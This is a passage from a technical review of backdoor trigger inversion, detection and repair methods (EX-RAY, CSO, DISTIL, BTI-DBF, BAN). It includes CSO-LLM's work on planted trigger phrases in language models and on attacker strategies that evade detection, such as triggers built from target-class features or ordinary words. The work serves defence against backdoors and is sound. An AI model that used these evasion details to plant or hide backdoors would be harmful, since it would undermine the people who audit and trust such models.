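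The scanner first finds a trigger that moves images from a victim class V to a target class T. EX-RAY then computes two masks over the feature maps of a late layer:

- The class mask, M₁, separates clean images of V from clean images of T.
- The trigger mask, M₂, separates clean images of V from the same images with the trigger added.

Each mask marks the smallest set of feature maps that decides between the two groups. For an image x_v from V and an image x_t from T, the class mask M has to satisfy

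h(g(x_t) ⊙ M + g(x_v) ⊙ (1 − M)) = T

h(g(x_v) ⊙ M + g(x_t) ⊙ (1 − M)) = V

The mask has to meet two conditions. Copying the marked feature maps from a T image into a V image must make the model predict T, and copying them from the V image into the T image must make it predict V. The search starts from a mask of all ones, which swaps everything, and shrinks it as long as both conditions hold. A mask weight between 0 and 1 mixes the values of the two images. The objective penalises the size of the mask, unlike BTI-DBF's.

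EX-RAY treats the trigger as natural if the two masks overlap enough:

sum(min(M₁, M₂)) > β · min(sum(M₁), sum(M₂))

The threshold β is between 0 and 1. Suppose a layer has four feature maps and the class mask is (1, 0.5, 0, 0). A trigger with the mask (1, 0.4, 0, 0.2) has an overlap of 1.4, which is 93% of the smaller mask's size, so it looks natural. A trigger with the mask (0, 0.2, 1, 0.6) has an overlap of 0.2, or 13%, so it looks planted.

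With few clean images, two masks for the same features can differ. EX-RAY therefore also tries each mask in place of the other, and treats the trigger as natural if the swaps still work on more than 80% of images. A model passes if all of its triggers are natural.

The conditions apply in both directions because a trigger can change a prediction by hiding features of V instead of adding features of T. In one clean model from TrojAI's third round, Liu and colleagues computed masks using only the copy from T to V. The class mask and the trigger mask shared only one feature map, although the trigger visibly resembled the symbol on the target sign. When the masks were computed in both directions, the two largely matched.

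Liu and colleagues tested EX-RAY on the training models from TrojAI rounds 2 to 4. They gave ABS generous limits on trigger size so that it would miss few planted triggers.

| Round and trigger type | Backdoored models found by ABS | With EX-RAY | Clean models flagged by ABS | With EX-RAY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, polygon | 254 of 276 | 198 | 218 of 552 | 19 |
| 2, filter | 260 of 276 | 204 | 293 of 552 | 32 |
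| 3, polygon | 235 of 252 | 200 | 208 of 504 | 46 |
| 3, filter | 213 of 252 | 149 | 334 of 504 | 39 |
| 4, polygon | 137 of 143 | 105 | 355 of 504 | 53 |
| 4, filter | 331 of 361 | 242 | 376 of 504 | 46 |

EX-RAY removed between 78% and 91% of the false alarms in these rounds, but it also rejected 15% to 30% of the correct detections. Liu and colleagues describe this as a small increase in missed backdoors, which seems to understate the loss, though the trade was clearly worth making for ABS at these settings. On the hidden test models of round 4, where defenders had only two to five clean images per class, EX-RAY raised the AUC from 0.549 to 0.902.

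The gain was less clear-cut with Neural Cleanse. In round 2, EX-RAY reduced Neural Cleanse's false alarms from 332 to 73 of 552 clean models, but it also reduced correct detections from 180 to 127 of 252 backdoored models.

Two of EX-RAY's mistakes show the idea's limits. In one backdoored model, the victim and target signs differed mainly in having a red or a white border. The planted trigger was a red polygon, so EX-RAY classified it as a natural feature. In one clean model, two signs were so alike that an arbitrary smudge could make the model misclassify one as the other. The smudge resembled neither sign's distinctive features, so EX-RAY did not remove the false alarm.

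EX-RAY also can't find anything the scanner missed. If ABS returns a junco's beak from a model that also contains a planted patch, EX-RAY correctly discards the beak, but the patch goes undetected. Avoiding this requires changing the search itself.

### Removing a class's own direction

In December 2025, Yang and colleagues proposed such a change, called class subspace orthogonalization (CSO), which adds an extra term to an existing detector. Their reasoning continues their linear example, in which a detector scores each class by the length of its weight vector.

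Suppose the target class has weights (0, 3, 2), where the 3 comes from clean images and the 2 from triggered ones. Its score is about 3.6. An ordinary class with weights (5, 0, 0), all from clean images, scores 5 and so looks more suspicious.

CSO adds a condition to the search for the highest-scoring input y:

l_k = max w_k · y, subject to ‖y‖ = 1 and y · y_i = 0 for every clean training image y_i of class k

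The input must now be at right angles to all of the class's own clean images. The ordinary class's weights are a weighted sum of those images, so its score drops to 0. The target class loses the 3 but keeps the 2, so it stands out however distinctive the other class was.

The argument requires the triggered images to contain something that no combination of the target's clean images can reproduce. With real images, strictly requiring an input to be at right angles to all of those clean images would also remove too much. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class and only 3,072 colour values per image, so the images of one class normally span the whole space, and no nonzero input is at right angles to all of them. The practical method therefore works on internal features and uses a penalty instead of the strict requirement.

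It first learns a feature mask v_k for each class k by applying BTI-DBF's mask objective to clean images of that class alone, and ten images are enough.

The search for a trigger then pays a penalty whenever its candidate input z resembles the class it is trying to reach:

C_t(z) = average over clean images x of class t of max(0, cos(g(z), g(x) ⊙ v_t))

The cosine is 1 when two sets of features point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Replacing negative values with 0 means the search gains nothing from features that point away from the class. Without this step, detection of a one-to-one BadNets attack fell from 96% to 70%.

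The masks here have a different role from the one in BTI-DBF, as the earlier three-feature model shows. In that model, a clean image of class 2, the target, has the features (0, 2, 0.2), where the 0.2 is faint activity in the backdoor unit. This activity makes the correct answer more likely for these images, so the mask for class 2 keeps the backdoor unit as a benign feature, which would ruin BTI-DBF's search.

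It does little harm to CSO. An input that activates only the backdoor unit has a cosine of 0.10 with (0, 2, 0.2), while one that activates only the ordinary class feature has a cosine of 0.995. The penalty still steers the search to the backdoor because the backdoor unit barely activates on clean images of the target class. If it were as active as the ordinary feature, the cosine would be 0.71 and the penalty would hide the backdoor.

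CSO can therefore easily handle a nearly silent backdoor unit, which BTI-DBF has difficulty separating. This could be one reason CSO works better at very low poisoning rates, although Yang and colleagues did not test that explanation.

### What the penalty adds to three detectors

Yang and colleagues added the penalty to Neural Cleanse, PT-RED and MMBD. PT-RED searches for the smallest pattern that, when added to images of one class, makes the model assign most of them to another, and treats an unusually small pattern as a sign of a backdoor. For each class, MMBD searches for any input, rather than a change to existing images, that maximises the margin (the class's logit minus the highest logit of any other class). It flags a class whose maximum margin is an outlier. Two of the CSO researchers, Miller and Kesidis, helped develop PT-RED and MMBD.

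The tests were the ones with minimal poisoning in which BTI-DBF did badly. The table gives the percentage of correct results on CIFAR-10. Each row covers ten models, with five runs per model. For a backdoored model, a result counts as correct only if it also names the target class.

| Models | MMBD | MMBD + CSO | Neural Cleanse | Neural Cleanse + CSO | PT-RED | PT-RED + CSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
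| Clean | 86 | 96 | 72 | 70 | 62 | 72 |
| BadNets | 82 | 92 | 90 | 100 | 0 | 54 |
| WaNet | 90 | 88 | 26 | 54 | 46 | 62 |
| IAD | 76 | 84 | 44 | 74 | 4 | 12 |
| Label-consistent | 30 | 76 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| BppAttack | 0 | 36 | 0 | 18 | 10 | 10 |

MMBD with CSO was the best detector overall. Its largest gain was on the label-consistent attack, from 30% to 76%. The improvement on clean models, from 86% to 96%, is only five trials out of 50, so it could come from a single model that stopped causing false alarms. But the same ten-percentage-point improvement appeared on the traffic signs and Tiny ImageNet, which makes chance less likely.

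Neural Cleanse still raised false alarms with the penalty. On CIFAR-10 they were about as common as before, and on Tiny ImageNet Neural Cleanse with CSO flagged 72% of clean models, down from 90%. One possible reason is that a small patch can change a prediction without resembling the class it leads to, in which case the penalty does not apply.

Even with CSO, MMBD detected only 36% of the BppAttack models on CIFAR-10. The BppAttack trigger seems to work partly by imitating the target class, which may explain the low detection rate. Clean images from other classes had an average cosine similarity of 0.26 with the target class's features. Adding the trigger raised this to 0.63, close to the 0.73 of real target-class images. Adding the BadNets trigger did not make images more similar to the target class.

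This can't be the full explanation. IAD triggers moved the features almost as far towards the target class, from 0.24 to 0.58, and MMBD with CSO still detected 84% of those models. It also detected every BppAttack model on the two other datasets. When Yang and colleagues raised the poisoning rate on CIFAR-10 to 10%, its detection rate rose to 88% for BppAttack and 100% for the label-consistent attack.

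BTI-DBF used 250 clean images per class in these tests, 25 times as many as CSO, but did not beat MMBD with CSO on any all-to-one attack on CIFAR-10. It did slightly better on the one-to-one versions of WaNet, IAD and BppAttack, but only with the lenient threshold that flagged every clean model.

Yang and colleagues also compared separate masks with a single mask for all classes, keeping the rest of CSO the same. The single mask reduced detection from 96% to 88% for a one-to-one BadNets attack, and from 70% to 36% for the more selective version, which adds correctly labelled triggered images. This supports using separate masks in CSO, but it doesn't show that they would improve BTI-DBF.

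The selective attack is still a problem for CSO. MMBD with CSO found 96% of the backdoors when the attacker added no correctly labelled triggered images, but 46% when these images made up 0.3% of the training set. The trigger still worked on about 89% of source-class images.

CSO is fairly easy to run. Detection changed little when the penalty's weight varied between 200 and 800, and five clean images per class worked almost as well as ten. Mislabelling 30% of the images reduced BadNets detection only from 96% to 90%. But with a single image per class, 30% of trials on clean models ended in a false alarm.

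*A Novel Latent-Class Attack and its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, 2026) also uses the penalty to look for a hidden class. The method searches for an input whose features match none of the known classes, but which the model confidently assigns to one of them.

### Words that belong to a class

All of these results are about detection, so they don't show whether the penalty helps to recover the planted trigger. Recovery is easier to measure in text, where a recovered word is either right or wrong. *CSO-LLM*, from June 2026, adapts the penalty to language models that classify by giving one of a fixed set of one-word answers.

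In one of its examples, the phrase "Tell me seriously" makes a model classify negative film reviews as positive. If a defender ranks the roughly 30,000 word pieces by how strongly each pushes the answer towards "positive", "Effective" comes first and "seriously" comes 830th, behind hundreds that simply sound positive. A blacklist of positive words would not help much, because the backdoored model also rates "seriously" as positive, with a probability of at least 0.98.

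With the penalty, "seriously" rises to second place and "Effective" falls to 2,354th. Unlike the penalty for images, this one compares the change that a phrase causes in the model's features with the direction from an example of the original class to an example of the target class. Words such as "Effective" change a review's features in that direction, while the planted phrase produces the same classification by changing them in a different direction.

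To recover whole phrases, the method adds one word piece at a time and keeps the 20 best candidates at each step. The researchers planted the three-word trigger in ten copies of Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model they had trained to sort questions by topic. The method recovered all 30 trigger words when the poisoned examples had false labels and 25 when the labels were correct. The same search found 8 and 5 without the penalty, and 10 and 12 with the simpler image-style penalty. All three versions succeeded every time for a trigger made of one rare token, "mb", so the penalty matters most when the trigger consists of ordinary words.

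This is much stronger evidence about inversion than the image tests provide, but the search took 1,400 minutes (about 23 hours) on a smaller model with two classes. A faster version that searches continuous word representations took 20 minutes and detected backdoors almost as well, but it does not return a readable trigger.

*CSO-LLM* also shows how to choose settings without knowing whether the model has a backdoor. The defender makes copies of the suspect model, plants a known trigger in some of them, and picks the layer and penalty weight that best expose it. Defenders of image models who have to rely on settings from earlier experiments could in principle do the same.

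### Triggers made from the target class

EX-RAY and CSO both assume that a planted trigger differs from the target class's own features, so an attacker could try to evade them by building the trigger from those features.

Liu and colleagues cut triggers of four sizes out of a picture of a dog and used them to backdoor CIFAR-10 models, ten for each size, with "dog" as the target class. ABS with EX-RAY found every backdoor when the trigger covered 80 or 120 of the image's 1,024 pixels, eight of ten at 160 pixels, and five of ten at 200.

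The largest piece also made clean models classify 70% of other images as dogs. Liu and colleagues argue that using it is hardly an attack, because it is almost the same as pasting in a dog. That is a fair point about the largest piece, but an attacker can still gain from such a trigger if the backdoor makes it more reliable than on a clean model.

In a similar test, Yang and colleagues blended a random 8 × 8 piece of a 16 × 16 pixel dog's face into each poisoned image. MMBD with CSO found every backdoor when the piece made up half of the blend or less, and 90% of them when it made up 80%. At 80%, triggered images had a cosine similarity of 0.64 with the features of the "dog" class, compared with 0.67 for real dogs.

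The high detection rate is hard to explain if CSO works only because triggers look different from the target class. The model may have memorised details of one dog's face that other dogs lack, which would give the search something to find. The test also doesn't show that CSO withstands this kind of attack better than EX-RAY. The 8 × 8 piece covers 64 pixels, fewer than the smallest piece in the EX-RAY test, and EX-RAY caught every backdoor that used that smallest piece.

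The limit is easier to reach in text. *CSO-LLM* used a word-by-word search that detected all ten models when the trigger for the answer "positive" was "magnificent", but none when it was "fabulous magnificent". These triggers have a drawback for the attacker, because the backdoor spreads to similar words. Twenty other positive words, such as "outstanding", changed the answer in a median of 42% of cases, compared with 13% for models with the "Tell me seriously" trigger. A filter that removes out-of-place words from the input also caught both trigger words.

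### Keeping adversarial noise out of the search

A candidate trigger can also be adversarial noise, which changes the prediction without resembling any class. A search over pixels can return such noise because it can return any pattern. *DISTIL* (Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues, 2025) tries to exclude it by searching the latent space of a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until a picture appears. The generator learned from about 64 million images, and its outputs tend to look like pictures instead of static.

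For a source class s and a target class t, DISTIL runs the generator for 50 steps. At each one it nudges the unfinished picture x in the direction

∇ log ( f(t | x) / f(s | x) )

where f is the suspect classifier. This raises the probability of the target class and lowers that of the source class. DISTIL also adds a little random noise at every step, on the theory that adversarial patterns stop working when something disturbs them slightly, while a planted trigger keeps working. It accepts the finished picture as a candidate trigger if the classifier assigns it to the target class with high probability, for example 95%, and otherwise tries again, up to five times.

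The method then adds the candidate to other images of the source class and averages the target class's probability minus the source class's probability. The model's score is the highest average over all pairs of classes. Mirzaei and colleagues expect this score to be higher in backdoored models because training has tied the trigger to the target class on many different images.

This procedure does not penalise class features. A generator trained on photographs can raise the probability of "bird" by drawing a realistic bird, and DISTIL relies on the scoring step to distinguish such a picture from a trigger. Class features can also transfer well between images, as shown by the dog pieces that worked on up to 70% of images in clean models. The method is therefore better suited to excluding adversarial noise than to excluding class features such as an aeroplane's wing.

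Mirzaei and colleagues compared DISTIL with eleven other methods at telling clean models from backdoored ones. On BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored models, DISTIL averaged 88.5% accuracy across three datasets and eleven attacks. BTI-DBF was next, at about 81%. On six TrojAI rounds, DISTIL averaged 81.4% and BTI-DBF about 68%. K-Arm, a scanner that concentrates on the most promising classes, did better than DISTIL in three of those rounds but scored only 61.7% in round 11, where DISTIL scored 80.4%. On models that locate objects in a scene, DISTIL scored 63.7%, while the best rival scored 54.3%, little better than guessing.

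The comparison included ABS without EX-RAY and MMBD without CSO, so it doesn't show which way of avoiding false triggers works best. But it is another independent test of BTI-DBF. On traffic-sign models, BTI-DBF identified the target class in about 65% of cases, well below the 94% to 100% in its developers' own tests. DISTIL identified it in about 72%.

The diffusion model accounts for most of DISTIL's advantage. When Mirzaei and colleagues searched the pixels directly with the same goal, accuracy in round 11 fell from 80.4% to 57.4%. Leaving out the random noise lowered accuracy by one to four percentage points, depending on the round.

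### What each method needs

The methods differ a good deal in what the defender must supply and how many searches they require. The table assumes a model with K classes.

| Method | How it avoids false triggers | Clean images | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTI-DBF | One feature mask for all classes | Usually 5% of the training set | One |
| EX-RAY | Masks for each pair of classes, applied afterwards | 2 to 20 per class in TrojAI | Those of the scanner |
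| CSO | One mask per class, with a penalty during the search | 10 per class with MMBD | One per class, or one per pair with PT-RED |
| DISTIL | Patterns restricted to what a generator can draw | None to search, some to score | One per ordered pair, or one per class in the fast version |

BTI-DBF is the only method that does not have to consider possible target classes one by one. This saves few searches on CIFAR-10 but many on ImageNet, where 1,000 classes make 999,000 ordered source-target pairs. DISTIL's fast version needs only 1,000 searches because it pairs each target with the class whose features resemble it least. In Mirzaei and colleagues' own results, this shortcut lowered accuracy by 2 to 6 percentage points in every TrojAI round, although they say it keeps the same detection power. It could also miss a one-to-one attack if it pairs the target with the wrong source class.

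DISTIL's full name includes the term "data-free", but this applies only to the search, since the scoring step needs images of the source class. When Mirzaei and colleagues let the search use clean images too, accuracy rose by up to 3.5 percentage points. They also chose most of the settings using TrojAI's training models, some of which have known backdoors. With fixed settings, accuracy fell by 2 to 7 points.

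CSO needs few images, but they have to cover every class, because without clean images of a class it has no features to penalise for that class. The output depends on the detector. MMBD returns a suspicious class and an input that the model strongly assigns to it, but no trigger to stamp on other images. Neural Cleanse and PT-RED do return triggers. Yang and colleagues did not compare these triggers with the planted ones and left repairing the model to later work, so it is unclear whether the penalty makes the triggers more useful for removing a backdoor.

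## How are inverted triggers used to repair a model or clean its inputs?

A defender who has recovered a trigger can retrain the model to ignore it or remove it from each image before classification. Xu and colleagues built both defences on BTI-DBF, with BTI-DBF (U) for unlearning the trigger and BTI-DBF (P) for cleaning the images.

### Unlearning in five rounds

BTI-DBF's inversion step produces a generator G, which turns a clean image x into a version G(x) that should activate the backdoor. The unlearning step keeps G fixed and adjusts the model's weights to minimise

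Σ [ ℓ(y, f(x)) + ℓ(y, f(G(x))) + ‖g(x) − g(G(x))‖ ]

The first loss preserves accuracy on clean images. The second trains the model to give the altered image its true label instead of the target class. The final distance term pulls the features of the clean and altered images together. Without it, the model could learn the correct labels by changing only its classification head, while the trigger still moved the features as far as before.

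No term contains the target class, so a defender can repair a model without knowing which class the attacker chose. But the repair depends on the generator G. If G just copies its input, the second loss equals the first and the distance is zero, so the repair reduces to ordinary fine-tuning on clean images.

BTI-DBF (U) alternates between inversion and repair for five rounds. A single round teaches the model to ignore only the changes that the generator G currently makes, and a backdoor usually responds to other patterns too. Retraining also alters the features, so the old mask no longer fits them. In each round, BTI-DBF (U) therefore learns a new mask from scratch, trains G further on the current model, and takes 20 unlearning steps.

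Xu and colleagues tested the alternation and the feature mask separately on CIFAR-10. The table gives the ASR after each version of the repair. Before the repair, every trigger had an ASR above 97%.

| Attack | Full method | Without alternation | Without the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.36% | 21.54% | 35.08% |
| Blended | 7.92% | 31.79% | 18.58% |
| WaNet | 0.94% | 10.51% | 28.39% |
| IAD | 1.22% | 6.84% | 33.87% |
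| BppAttack | 5.02% | 42.31% | 84.44% |

Alternation helped against every attack and lowered BA by at most 1.7 percentage points. Some of the gain may come from longer training rather than new triggers, because five rounds contain five times as many unlearning steps as one.

The mask made an even larger difference for every attack except Blended. Xu and colleagues also report that removing it lowers the BA in all cases. Their results show this for image cleaning but not for unlearning, where the BA for Blended, WaNet and BppAttack was higher without the mask.

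### Cleaning the images instead

Defenders who can't or don't want to change a model's weights can alter its input images instead, but crude alterations damage the content as well as the trigger. *REFINE* demonstrates this on a BadNets model with two methods that don't use a recovered trigger. One shrinks each image and pads the edges, and the other hides parts of the image and reconstructs them. For both, stronger settings lowered the attack success rate but also the accuracy on benign images. A recovered trigger can reduce this tradeoff by indicating what to remove.

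BTI-DBF (P) trains a second network, C, to undo what the generator does. For each clean image, it minimises the sum of two losses:

purification loss: ℓ(y, f(C(G(x)))) + ‖g(x) − g(C(G(x)))‖ + ‖x − C(G(x))‖

benign loss: ℓ(y, f(C(x))) + ‖g(x) − g(C(x))‖ + ‖x − C(x)‖

The purification loss applies to images that the generator has altered. The model should classify the cleaned images correctly, and their features and pixels should be close to those of the originals. The benign loss has the same goals for images that had no trigger, since the defender will send every image through C. When Xu and colleagues left out the benign loss, the BA fell sharply. They suggest that C then distorts the whole image without learning to preserve its content.

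This defence also runs for five rounds, although the classifier never changes. From the second round on, the generator must find changes that still move the unprotected features after C has cleaned the image. C then learns to remove those changes too. For IAD, this reduced the ASR from about 21% to below 4%.

The defender can also use the cleaning network to detect triggered images by classifying each image before and after cleaning and flagging it if the two predictions differ. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, this method caught 99.01% of triggered images, and 93.28% of the images it flagged carried the trigger.

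That second figure depends on how common triggered images are. If the test set contained equal numbers of clean and triggered images, the detector must have flagged about 7% of the clean ones. At the same error rates, if only one image in a thousand carried a trigger, about 99% of the flagged images would be clean.

### Results in the original tests

On CIFAR-10, the traffic signs and the 100-class ImageNet subset, Xu and colleagues report that both defences reduced every attack's ASR to below 10%. Unlearning lowered BA by less than 5 percentage points, and cleaning lowered it by less than 6. Their tables give inconsistent results for the label-consistent attack, so the CIFAR-10 figures below omit it.

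| Attack | BA before | BA after unlearning | BA after cleaning | ASR after unlearning | ASR after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 92.82% | 92.00% | 90.28% | 1.36% | 1.23% |
| Blended | 93.08% | 91.60% | 89.13% | 7.92% | 1.00% |
| WaNet | 94.53% | 90.82% | 89.14% | 0.94% | 1.60% |
| IAD | 94.07% | 91.91% | 90.21% | 1.22% | 3.73% |
| BppAttack | 93.88% | 90.98% | 89.39% | 5.02% | 2.52% |

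Cleaning reduced accuracy more than unlearning did for all five attacks. But it worked much better against Blended, the attack for which unlearning left the highest ASR.

The defences also worked on larger problems. On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, unlearning left an ASR of 4.16% for BadNets and 2.84% for WaNet, and lowered BA by less than 3 points. For all-to-all attacks on CIFAR-10, unlearning left an ASR of at most 2.81%.

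I-BAU repairs a model without recovering a trigger, by searching for small input changes that mislead the model and training the model to resist them. On the traffic signs, it left every ASR at 0.05% or lower and kept a higher BA than BTI-DBF (U) for all five attacks. It failed on the ImageNet subset. For Blended, the BA dropped from 72.38% to 53.47%, and the trigger still worked on 98.41% of images. BTI-DBF (U) reduced that ASR to 5.42% and kept a BA of 71.11%. Inversion therefore had a clear advantage on the larger images, but the backdoors in the traffic-sign models were easy to remove without it.

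### A less favourable retest

Xu, Liu and colleagues ran BTI-DBF (U) with its default settings on their own CIFAR-10 models when they developed BAN. They also tested plain fine-tuning on clean images, a baseline that the original tests lacked. The table gives the ASR after each repair.

| Attack | No repair | Plain fine-tuning | BTI-DBF (U) | BAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.41% | 87.81% | 13.12% | 1.97% |
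| Blended | 100% | 99.99% | 100% | 4.10% |
| WaNet | 99.37% | 1.10% | 4.89% | 0.91% |
| IAD | 97.88% | 0.46% | 1.59% | 1.48% |
| BppAttack | 99.93% | 4.46% | 2.73% | 2.58% |
| Average | 99.32% | 38.76% | 24.47% | 2.21% |

BTI-DBF (U) had no effect on Blended. It worked well on WaNet, IAD and BppAttack, but plain fine-tuning removed those backdoors about as well, so these results are weak evidence that the recovered triggers helped. In this test, the recovered trigger clearly helped only against BadNets.

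Part of the discrepancy on Blended may come from the trigger. The retest used twice the original's blend ratio but kept the same default limit on the generator's changes, so the generator may have been unable to reproduce the stronger trigger. The training settings also differed.

A more specific explanation is the feature mask, which kept almost every feature for Blended. The generator then copies its input, and unlearning becomes plain fine-tuning. Plain fine-tuning left the ASR at 99.99%, almost the same as BTI-DBF (U). Penalizing mask size fixed detection of Blended and might also fix the repair, but Xu, Liu and colleagues report repair results only for the original version.

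In the retest, accuracy also fell much more on datasets with more classes. On Tiny ImageNet, BTI-DBF (U) reduced the ASR of WaNet and IAD to below 1%, but BA fell from about 58% to 39%. Plain fine-tuning left BA at about 52% and ASR below 2%. On a 200-class ImageNet subset, BTI-DBF (U) lowered BA by 12 to 14 points, compared with at most about 4 on the 100-class subset in the original tests. Default settings that suit CIFAR-10 may not suit these datasets.

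The two studies have similar results on all-to-all attacks, for which BTI-DBF (U) left an average ASR of 2.49% in the retest. Their results differ again on transformers. In the original tests, the ASR after unlearning was at most 5.65% on a vision transformer. In the retest, which used a related design called a Swin transformer, the ASR was 99.99% for BadNets, 100% for Blended and 61.16% for IAD.

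### Fine-tuning on neuron noise

BAN's repair needs no recovered trigger. Xu, Liu and colleagues argue that plain fine-tuning often fails because clean images do not activate the backdoor, so training has little reason to change it. BAN activates the backdoor from inside the model, with the same neuron noise that it uses for detection, and then minimises

ℓ(y, f(x)) + λ·ℓ(y, f′(x))

where f′ is the model with the noise added. The second loss trains the model to give the correct label even when the noise activates the backdoor. The weight λ is 0.5, and the repair takes 25 epochs on 5% of the training data.

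On the five CIFAR-10 attacks, BAN lowered the average BA from 93.80% to 92.43%, while BTI-DBF (U) lowered it to 90.71%. BAN also repaired BadNets models with poisoning rates from 1% to 50%, leaving an ASR of at most 3.56%. Its weakest result was an ASR of 26.20% for Blended on the Swin transformer.

Xu, Liu and colleagues chose BAN's training settings by comparing ten combinations on BppAttack, while BTI-DBF (U) ran with its defaults. This gives BAN an advantage, but probably not a decisive one, since its average ASR stayed below 3% with all ten combinations. But BppAttack is an easy case, because plain fine-tuning also removes it. It is unclear how sensitive BAN is to its settings on Blended, the hardest of the five attacks for the other methods.

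### What happens when the trigger is wrong

Unlearning a wrong trigger amounts to adversarial training, because the model learns to give the correct label despite a misleading change to the image. This can weaken the planted trigger as a side effect, or it can reduce accuracy and leave the backdoor in place.

Both can happen in the three-feature model from the worked example, which has logits 2·a1 for class 1 and 2·a2 + 3·a3 for class 2. The real trigger gives image A the features (2, 0, 2). Suppose inversion instead returns the change that adds a benign feature of class 2, giving (2, 2, 0.2). The model assigns both altered images to class 2.

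Unlearning trains the model to output "class 1" in either case. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the activation it multiplies. Suppose training raises the weight on a1 by half its activation and lowers the weights on a2 and a3 by half of theirs.

| Model | Weights on a1, a2, a3 | Logits, image A with the real trigger | Logits, clean image B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 2, 2, 3 | 4 and 6 | 0 and 4.6 |
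| After unlearning the real trigger | 3, 2, 2 | 6 and 4 | 0 and 4.4 |
| After unlearning the wrong trigger | 3, 1, 2.9 | 6 and 5.8 | 0 and 2.6 |

Both repairs stop the real trigger. But the repair that used the wrong trigger works only because the model now relies more on a1, and the backdoor unit keeps nearly all of its weight. If the real trigger raised a3 to 2.2 instead of 2, it would work again. This repair also makes the model much less confident about image B, an ordinary picture of class 2, because unlearning halved the weight on the feature that identifies it.

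Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) generalize this idea in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*. They treat normal training, backdoor training and unlearning as three tasks that a model learns one after another. They conclude that for the model to forget the backdoor task but not the clean task, unlearning has to align with the former and be orthogonal to the latter. In practice, the altered images should closely match the backdoor features while keeping the original content. They consider BTI-DBF's inversion too limited to achieve this for attacks that entangle benign and backdoor features.

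I-BAU is not designed to recover the planted trigger, yet it reduced every attack success rate to below 10% on CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs. On the Blended model for the ImageNet subset, its main effect was to lower accuracy.

Without BTI-DBF's mask, the generator rarely identified the right target for WaNet and IAD, but unlearning the generator's changes still removed much of both triggers' effect. This evidence is more ambiguous because the wrong triggers may have helped, or the improvement may have come from training on clean images, which was enough to remove both backdoors in the retest.

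A wrong trigger can be just as harmful when cleaning images. *REFINE* warns that a cleaning network trained on a wrong trigger may disrupt the image's benign features and leave the planted trigger largely intact. In the paper's tests, BTI-DBF cleaned BadNets images well but did poorly on Blended images, whose trigger it had not recovered.

### Comparisons with other repairs

*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* compares BTI-DBF (U) with four other fine-tuning repairs on 12 known attacks. Its BTI-DBF results for BadNets, Blended, WaNet, IAD and BppAttack are identical to those in the BAN paper, which comes from the same group, so they don't count as a second retest. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) after repair for six of the other attacks on CIFAR-10.

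| Attack | Plain fine-tuning | I-BAU | BTI-DBF (U) | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-consistent | 88.52% | 5.11% | 4.37% | 1.91% |
| Adap-Blended | 98.73% | 37.31% | 7.09% | 22.40% |
| AdvDoor | 68.68% | 16.99% | 100% | 1.23% |
| Narcissus | 92.91% | 51.74% | 98.11% | 23.98% |
| DFST | 2.07% | 19.11% | 22.34% | 0.00% |
| DFBA | 10.10% | 100% | 100% | 5.24% |

BTI-DBF (U) was the best of these four methods against Adap-Blended, but it failed completely against three attacks. It left an average ASR of 38% across all 12 attacks, only slightly better than plain fine-tuning at 43%, even though it used 5% of the training data and the other repairs used 1%. FT-SAM, which uses no trigger, left an average ASR of about 5%. It fine-tunes the model in a way that reduces unusually large neuron weights, which often belong to a backdoor.

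The design of BTI-DBF may explain two of the failures, those against AdvDoor and Narcissus. Both attacks use adversarial patterns that draw on features of the target class. As with Grond, a mask that protects those features would steer the generator away from the planted trigger, so the repair would never train on anything like it. DFBA is different because the attacker edits a few weights to create a path through one neuron in each layer, without poisoning any data. Plain fine-tuning removed most of that backdoor, which suggests that training on the wrong altered images can be worse than training on none.

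A ranking of defences from one set of tests may not hold in another. Abad, Krček and colleagues (*SoK*, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own. They didn't test BTI-DBF, and tested BAN only as a detector, but their findings are relevant to why retests disagree. Most defences gave very different results on different datasets. They ran each defence with its default settings, which they acknowledge probably made several look worse than they could be. When they repeated a BadNets test ten times on CIFAR-100, the ASR also varied widely between runs for more than half of the defences. Neither the original repair results for BTI-DBF (U) nor the BAN retest reports variation between runs.

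Abad and colleagues also found that many defences reduce accuracy on models with no backdoor. On CIFAR-100, clean models averaged about 40% accuracy after I-BAU and 68% after NAD, another repair method. Xu and colleagues do not report what BTI-DBF (U) does to a clean model. The effect on clean models matters because the method always produces a generator, and a defender who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor may repair it as a precaution.

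## Does unlearning an inverted trigger remove the backdoor?

The repair results so far measure how often the planted trigger still works. A low attack success rate can mean that the backdoor is gone, or that the model no longer responds to one pattern but keeps most of what it learned from the poisoned images. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* that repairs often disable the trigger and leave the backdoor in place.

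### Many patterns, one region of feature space

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and the feature extractors in these tests reduce it to 512 features, so many different images must have similar features. Abad and colleagues compare this to a hash function, which turns inputs of any length into short outputs. Cryptographers design hash functions so that nobody can find two inputs with the same output, but a backdoor has no such protection. If the planted trigger moves an image's features into a region that the classification head assigns to the target class, other patterns should be able to do the same.

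To find the way into that region, the researchers define a backdoor direction. With g as the feature extractor and T(x) as a clean image x with the planted trigger, the direction is

d = (mean of g(T(x)) − mean of g(x)) / ‖mean of g(T(x)) − mean of g(x)‖

The means run over clean images that the model classifies correctly, and the division gives d a length of 1.

The argument that alternative triggers must exist rests on several assumptions. The planted trigger has to survive most small disturbances, such as image compression. Clean images have to keep their class under most small disturbances, but not all, because the trigger can itself be a small disturbance that changes the class. The trigger also has to shift most images roughly along d, and a shift along d has to raise the target class's logit far more than the others. Finally, the network has to compress its inputs enough for many different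 pixel changes to cause the same shift.

Abad and colleagues tested the direction d in a BadNets model by moving the features of 100 clean CIFAR-10 images along it. The average probability of the target class rose from about 7% to about 90% at 60% of the trigger's full shift, and to nearly 100% at the full shift.

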